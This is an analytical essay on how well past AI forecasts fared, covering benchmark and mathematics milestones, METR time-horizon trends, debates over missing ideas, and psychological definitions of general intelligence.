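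Todd did better on time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October. His forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year may turn out too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

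Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Doing so was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed again, but the new trend continued.

Todd's other reason is an arithmetic mistake. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. When a benchmark is very hard, early gains look tiny even if the score is growing by a large factor. Suppose a model scores 2% and its successor scores 4% six months later. A forecaster who adds 2 points every six months will expect 10% two years after the first score, while one who doubles the score every six months will expect 32%. The doubling has to slow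 down as the score approaches 100%, but by then the forecast made by adding points is far too low.

Neither reason has much to do with ideas about intelligence, since a person could extrapolate a trend incorrectly whatever they think machines lack. Todd's third reason, which concerns mathematics, has more to do with them.

### Mathematics

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

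In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September the company published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed on November 20. The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that proof the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The wait was less than two years, compared with the roughly thirty that researchers had expected.

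Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights, and that this lowered his estimate. His belief that insight is a separate ability, which is an informal conception of intelligence, thus affected his forecast. However, he was recalling his reasons after the event, and he also says he failed to foresee how quickly AI would master problems with known answers.

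Some people did expect the breakthrough. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that takes mostly money and hard work, which people can often schedule, from progress that depends on a new idea. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No one could say how long that would take, so they thought that any forecast of such an event needed a much wider range. A forecaster who took that advice might still have chosen 2054 as a median but would have left a fair amount of probability for the 2020s. The published median was too late, but it does not show how many of the researchers left that probability, so it cannot show that they were overconfident.

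### Forecasts that were too fast

Some recent forecasts have also been too early. In 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. "Smarter" is vague, and by late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis before any mathematician did. But the leading models still failed Epoch's test of ordinary office work in November 2026, so Musk was wrong if he meant anything like AGI.

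*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a better test because it contains many dated predictions. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who also co-wrote the scenario, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantities they could measure.

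The average hides differences between the predictions. The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, whereas the scenario's leading companies reached that value in June. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The pace estimate rose as more data came in, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

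In November, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

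Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reality is falling further behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their employees give to AI. At OpenAI, the length of the real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less, so the two sides may partly describe different companies. They also measure different things, since a company could speed up its research by using AI for many short tasks.

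Like *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made an ambitious forecast that has done fairly well so far. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI was likely by 2027. In 2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

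### Jobs and growth

Forecasts of modest economic effects have held up. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026, AI had not greatly affected economic growth or employment. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania concludes that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that the growth and job losses have not appeared.

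These correct forecasts are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Employment and output change slowly, so someone who always predicted little change would have been right in most years. That rule also beat most individuals in the persuasion tournament. It would fail badly when employers start replacing workers in large numbers, which is the period that matters most for AGI.

The results suggest that accurate forecasts of AI capabilities are a poor guide to AI's economic effects, at least over a year or two. For example, a forecaster could have been right about every benchmark since 2024 and still have expected mass unemployment much too soon. This matters for anyone who defines AGI by its economic effects.

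### Ranges that were too narrow

Most of these results concern whether forecasts were too early or too late, but the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini collected evidence about forecasters' confidence. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as what share of human contestants the best AI would have beaten in a programming contest. For each question, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

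Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could tell that many readers' forecasts would be wrong before the results were known. If five people are 90% sure that an AI will beat between 50% and 70% of contestants, and five others are 90% sure that it will beat between 80% and 95%, at least half of them will be wrong. On the actual programming question, no possible result would fall within more than half of the readers' ranges, although anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful.

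This is some of the best evidence of overconfidence about AI, because it doesn't depend on how AI turns out. But people also give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate the lengths of rivers or the dates of battles. Carlini's readers may have been overconfident about AI for the same reasons, whatever they believed about intelligence.

More careful forecasters can also differ greatly in how wide their ranges are. In August 2026, Lifland and two colleagues used the same model and evidence to forecast when there would be an "automated coder", which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three forecasters assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

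| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are only about two years apart, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers just over three years, while Lifland's covers 43. Lifland allows far more for the chance that something will go slowly. The arrival of automated coders in 2028 would not show which of the two had the right amount of confidence.

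### From milestones to AGI dates

Milestones are the only part of the record that is growing quickly, so it is tempting to use them to correct people's AGI dates. The superforecasters underestimated AI on all four of the tournament's AI results listed above, for example, which might suggest that their AGI dates are also too late. How strong that evidence is depends on how closely the four results are connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the superforecasters' probabilities:

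0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 32,000, and a forecaster who thought something so unlikely just before it happened would deserve very little trust. But the same improvement in language models produced all four results. If they could only happen together, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That would still be a bad miss, but closer to one mistake than to four.

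The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters seem. Researchers usually build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, and companies then work to improve on them, so scores have more room to surprise people by rising than by falling. The right answer to questions about dramatic events, such as mass unemployment or a catastrophic attack, tends to be "no". Forecasters as a group can therefore seem too cautious when asked about benchmarks and too excited when asked about dramatic events.

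Some records lack the information needed to judge confidence. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It makes about ten specific predictions a year without giving probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 48% is an excellent hit rate for long shots or a poor one for near-certainties.

The date of a milestone can also depend on when someone tries to reach it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly* reports that a mathematician got a publicly available model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture. If so, the ability may have existed before OpenAI announced the result, and a forecaster who missed the date may have misjudged people's interest in the problem as much as AI progress.

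The greatest difficulty is that accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't necessarily imply accurate forecasts of AGI. In the survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains how this can happen by comparing two forecasters, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores show about progress towards AGI. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how close it is. If scores rise as both expect, neither has a reason to change his mind about when AGI will arrive.

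In the persuasion tournament, too, accuracy on the resolved questions did not help show which view was right. The more accurate participants did not differ consistently from the less accurate ones in their beliefs about the long-run risk from AI. This finding is about risk rather than the date of AGI, but the two are related, since people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to fear it by 2100.

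The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

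## Can a forecast be confident without a theory of intelligence?

Scientists have no agreed theory of what AGI requires. A forecaster who doesn't know what is missing seems to have no basis for saying that researchers will soon supply it, or that they won't. Yet people confidently predict both early and late dates. Some of them say they don't need a theory because they can measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend.

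### How many ideas are missing?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AGI depends on significant ideas about intelligence, and that people probably don't have all of them yet. He defended this view against another researcher, Abram Demski, in a 2025 written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Both men used "AGI" to mean a system that keeps improving itself until it is better than people at almost everything, which is a stronger definition than most.

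Benson-Tilsen had often asked people who expect AGI soon to explain their reasoning. By his account, they see AI succeeding at more and more tasks and expect the trend to extend to truly creative work. He wanted to know what justifies that extension. He argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. A computer won't contain them by accident, any more than a pile of steel happens to be a bridge. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and he sees no strong evidence that present systems have most of them. He concludes that forecasters know little about when AGI will arrive and should spread their probability over many decades.

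He also thinks that chatbots showed two things: the systems are more generally intelligent than expected, and fluent conversation needs less general intelligence than expected. In his view, people draw only the first conclusion. Demski partly agreed. He had expected a machine that could talk so well to understand much more.

Demski first argued that the writing of leading models had risen from elementary school level in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn from human writing, so one would expect them to stop at the human level. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, but pointed out that AI companies had already changed their methods twice to get past such limits. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training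 it on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good, and training it on problems with checkable answers raises the limit again, because no person has to judge the result.

Someone who had heard an earlier debate between the two compared this to whack-a-mole, where another mole pops up as soon as the player hits one. Demski might have an answer to every weakness that critics had named, but there would be others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. They also don't need to solve every problem themselves, since an AI that is good enough at AI research could take over the work.

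Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up research, but he doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He argued that most scientists never have the kind of idea he had in mind, and that spare time doesn't produce one. He gave less than a 4% chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by 2030.

Much of this disagreement is about how many ideas are missing. Suppose that researchers have to find the missing ideas one after another, and that each takes ten years on average but could come at any time. The chance of finding all *n* of them within *t* years is then

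P = 1 − e^(−t/10) × [1 + (t/10) + (t/10)²/2! + … + (t/10)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

The ten years are invented, but the table shows how strongly the forecast depends on *n*.

| Ideas missing | All found within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 59% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% | 73% |
| 8 | about 0% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Equal chance of each | 12% | 40% | 71% |

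The last row applies to someone who has no idea which of the other rows is right. It gives AGI a fair chance of arriving within five years and a fair chance of taking more than fifty. To reach Demski's 60%, this person would have to think it more likely than not that nothing important is missing. If AI tripled the speed of research, the 12% would rise to 32%, still well short of 60%. To go below 4%, they would have to be nearly certain that more than one idea is missing.

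In one scenario of Demski's own forecast, present methods are enough and AGI arrives while investment in computing is still growing very fast. He thinks this growth can't last much beyond 2030, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, he gives it a much lower chance of arriving in any later year. He also admitted that his date depended on whom he had talked to last. He put AGI decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

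Events since then have favored Demski. In 2025 he found that models asked to prove a new theorem usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that newer versions only made the mistake harder to spot. The following year Claude did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Benson-Tilsen could say that a proof in an established field needs a different kind of creativity from a new idea about intelligence, and he may be right. But he could make the same argument after any AI success, so it would be stronger if he named in advance an achievement that would change his mind.

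### Ignorance and late dates

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, made the opposite complaint. In *Overconfident Pessimism* he described leading scientists who agreed with him that the future is very hard to predict, then told him that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He thought this was a contradiction, because people who don't know what a technology requires can't know that it requires a lot, so they should widen their range of dates in both directions.

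His examples include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and by 1951 a reactor was producing electricity. Muehlhauser suspects that Wright was so close to the difficulties that he took his failure to see a solution as evidence that it was far off. "AI will not arrive for fifty years" is also a strong claim, but it sounds like scientific caution because it is phrased as a denial. A reader of the essay added that scientists who wrongly predict a breakthrough look like mere enthusiasts, while those who wrongly deny one lose little prestige.

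Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight. Many people correctly said that cheap flying cars were a long way off, but people rarely quote them. Muehlhauser conceded part of this point when he withdrew his accusation that the scientists were overconfident, because he would have needed to see how their other predictions turned out. The inconsistency remains whether or not the late dates prove right.

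Confident pessimism can also be justified. One reader mentioned travel at close to the speed of light, where engineers know roughly what a spacecraft would need and that no practical engine comes near it. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AGI. Another reader suggested that a problem's solution is far off if even much easier related problems look out of reach, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

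Muehlhauser's argument applies to Benson-Tilsen only in part. Ignorance alone can't produce a figure as low as 4%, because forecasters who are equally ignorant can spread the probability in different ways. A forecaster who spreads it evenly over the next hundred years gives AGI a 5% chance in the first five. One who spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale from one to a hundred years, so that one to ten years is as likely as ten to a hundred, gives it 35%. Benson-Tilsen's low figure comes from his belief that deep ideas are necessary and rare, which is a simple theory of intelligence. That theory gives him a reason to expect a late date, but his confidence is justified only to the extent that the theory is.

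Muehlhauser cites a simple technique for people who find it hard to widen their ranges. When people give a range that they are 80% sure contains the answer, the answer typically falls inside it only 30–40% of the time. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman raised this to nearly 60% by asking for the low and high ends separately, so that people had to think of reasons for each. An AGI forecaster would imagine that AGI arrived in 2028 and explain how, then imagine that it still hadn't arrived in 2070 and explain why.

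People can also talk mostly about early dates without being confident in them. A commenter on *broad timelines*, an online post arguing for wide ranges of arrival dates, agreed with its apparent thesis but thought most people should still plan for AGI to arrive soon, partly because an early arrival would be more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen worries that too many people plan this way, so too little work is being done on projects that would take twenty years to help.

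### METR's time horizon

Engineers predicted the number of transistors on a chip fairly well for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it growing. Many forecasters hope to do the same for AI with METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the model is usually much faster.

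METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the collection then had about 230 tasks, and each model typically attempted each of them eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time *t*. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

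where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures give a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. A forecaster who thinks AGI must be as dependable as a good surgeon therefore can't get its date from the usual charts.

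If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In April 2026 the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. METR's first analysis, in 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the doubling time has since been closer to four months. The table starts from three hours and uses both rates.

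| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | 6 months (October 2026) | 10 months (February 2027) |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months (March 2028) | 41 months (September 2029) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 months (June 2029) | 66 months (October 2031) |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | 59 months (March 2031) | 103 months (November 2034) |

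So far the faster rate has fitted better. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach about 8.5 hours by October 2026, and figures in Naam's essay imply about nine hours for OpenAI's latest models. The nine-hour figure is an estimate based on the models' scores on other benchmarks, because METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Errors in the starting figure have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the dates in the table by only about five months. The doubling time could still be biased if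 METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, because the longer tasks would then be harder than their times suggest.

### What the trend leaves open

METR's data doesn't show which row of the table counts as AGI. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to solve a hard, well-defined problem might choose a working month, while someone who thinks it includes running a long project with many changes of direction might choose a year or more. Choosing a year instead of a month makes the forecast date 15 months later at the faster rate and more than two years later at the slower rate.

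Professional forecasters have to make the same choice. The AI Futures Project long relied on time horizons to predict the automated coder described earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would require from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. In August, Lifland and colleagues said a huge weakness of the method is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

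Continuing a trend also means assuming something about its future shape. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It didn't try to estimate where growth will level off, because a curve that eventually flattens looks just like steady doubling in its early stages. Small changes in the doubling time also affect the forecast. If every doubling takes four months, the working-year target is reached after about 38 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it is reached after about 25 months, and if each takes 10% longer, after about 58.

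People have misjudged the shape of the curve before. When GPT-5's 25-minute horizon came out, a LessWrong commenter called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which projected a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. The scenario was too fast, but only by a few months. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had about seven times GPT-5's horizon.

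A forecaster who thinks that AI lacks an essential ability can't get a date from the trend. Critics most often mention continual learning, the ability to learn permanently from experience, as an employee does over the first months in a job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that its absence was a main reason why companies found it hard to replace workers with AI. (Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes him among the people who moved toward earlier dates.) METR's tasks can't measure continual learning because they are self-contained, and METR compares the models it tests to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. A model could therefore go from three-hour tasks to month-long ones and still retain nothing about its employer after a hundred days of work.

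The best answer to this objection is that people can't complete a year-long project without learning from it, so a model that can't learn should eventually get stuck, and its horizon should stop growing. On this view, the trend will eventually show whether continual learning is essential, but it hasn't yet. The operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 built in eight days suggests that a model can finish some long projects without continual learning. Programming is a favorable case, though, because the half-finished code records what the model has done so far, while a nurse or a manager has to remember much that nobody writes down.

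### Confidence about 2027

The AI Futures Project's update of November 10, 2026 is among the most confident forecasts of early AGI from people who publish their methods. Its forecasters all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to AGI on a demanding definition. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

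Lifland and colleagues' largest single reason was METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and then use several methods to predict the arrival of the superhuman researcher.

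| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

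The dates are close together but not independent, because the methods use much of the same evidence about the same few companies. If Anthropic's speed-up is overestimated, several of the dates could be too early. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and one skeptic said the published version "is missing too much".

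This forecast also depends on an idea of what present AI lacks. Much like Demski, its authors expect a superhuman researcher to find whatever is missing, so they don't require a theory of general intelligence. But they need a view of what research requires, and they think the main thing still missing is "research taste", the judgement to choose promising experiments and ideas. In a typical run of the model that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of an average human researcher in September 2026.

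METR's own tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published ten days after the update, make that doubtful. They cover longer and more open-ended tasks than the original collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing tests is only one kind of research, and Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released, so the result doesn't refute the forecast. But it suggests that public models lack some of the ability the forecast most depends on.

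Not everyone who takes the evidence seriously accepts the 2027 date. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The trend on real work

Naam has perhaps the best skeptical answer, because he doesn't rely on any claim about what machines can never do. He compares METR's trend with a different one. Benchmarks suggest that models can handle tasks that take people most of a working day, with an 80% success rate. But when Naam uses data from inside the companies, adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, the comparable figure for real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He argues that benchmark designers leave out much of what makes real work difficult because they need tasks that a computer can score.

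A lower starting point wouldn't delay AGI much by itself. The benchmark figure is about 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, a gap of five doublings, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. Naam's more serious point is that the real figure has grown slowly since June. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the AI Futures Project may have credited AI with progress that came from higher spending.

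OpenAI's figures are less discouraging than Naam's. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks of different lengths without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete about one time in four therefore more than doubled in seven months, so their progress on real work has kept up with at least the slower of METR's two trends. Naam uses an 80% success rate, at which progress has been slower. Both results could be true if AI is quickly becoming able to do long tasks sometimes, but only slowly becoming able to do them reliably. Some of the agents' improvement may also come from employees learning which tasks to give them.

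Which trend a forecaster should follow depends on how reliable AGI must be. One good research result can make up for many failed attempts if someone can tell which one is good, so a 50% success rate may be enough to speed up research greatly. Most jobs require being right nearly every time. A forecaster who expects automated researchers to build everything else can therefore use the trend for 50% success, while one who wants to know when AI will be able to do most jobs has more reason to use Naam's figures.

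The next year should show which trend is the better guide to research. If the real-work horizon at OpenAI doubles every four months from now on, it will be a little over two hours by October 2027. If it is still below half an hour then, a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 will look very unlikely.

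## What changes when general intelligence is measured with the tools of psychology?

Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons still have to decide which length of task would count as AGI. An explicit definition of general intelligence could settle that. Computer scientists have proposed several, and the most recent ones draw on the work of psychologists, who have been testing human abilities for more than a century. If forecasters all replaced their informal conceptions with the same definition, they would be predicting the same event, though they might still disagree about its date.

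### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for anything that can act, including people, dogs and robots. They collected definitions from psychologists and other experts, and concluded that intelligence is the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

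The formula is a weighted sum of the rewards that the agent π can expect to earn in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in *K*(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.

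The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It earned a high reward in one environment, chess, which has a small weight, and almost no reward in any other. Legg and Hutter show that a very simple program would score higher by recording which actions have brought rewards and usually repeating them. No one using the formula in 1997 would have mistaken Deep Blue's victory for a step toward AGI.

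The formula does little to help forecast dates, however, because no program can calculate *K* exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is hard. Nobody knows what a person would score either, so no score can be identified as human level. The choice of weights is also open to dispute, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Describing a hospital ward takes a very long program, so success there would add almost nothing to a system's score, although it matters greatly to anyone forecasting when AI could replace nurses.

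### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that is easier to test, in which intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Enough training data can produce skill at almost any single task, so on this view a program that plays Go brilliantly after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after ten. AGI would be a system that can learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

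Chollet built a test on this idea, and the foundation he later co-founded has extended it. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. It compares the number of moves an AI system needs with the number people need (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

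The early ARC-AGI-1 scores below come from a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024), and the latest scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Test | Early scores | A later score | Best by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 75.7% in December 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% in 2025 (contest winner) | 89.2% in June 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | below 1% in March 2026 | 30.2% in July 2026 | 100% |

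A forecaster who treated these percentages as measures of how far AI had left to go would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and then o3 reached 75.7% within the year. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months. A low starting score is weak evidence of how long a test will stay hard for AI, since every version of ARC-AGI is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

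The designers also wrongly expected that even a model that could solve the games would need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. A developer of the games had told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that a perfect score would not show that AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not while the test remained unsolved. The foundation took this position before any model passed, so it can't fairly be accused of raising its standard afterward. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Forecasters can learn little more from a test that can only rule AGI out once models pass it.

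The result also depends on how efficiency is measured. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves, so the score doesn't reflect how long a model reasons between them or the vast amount of text and practice in its training. Some of that practice may have been on the earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colors although nobody had given it the code, which the ARC Prize Foundation takes as a strong sign that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. If the score included all this training, people might still be far more efficient than any model.

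### Ten areas of human ability

Psychologists measure intelligence by testing many abilities. The model they use most widely to classify these abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. They and others built it using factor analysis, which groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as remembering a list of words at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

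*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out physical abilities and sorts the rest into ten areas worth 10 points each. A system that earns all 100 points is AGI. Many university graduates would fall short of this standard because it requires mastery in every area.

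| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

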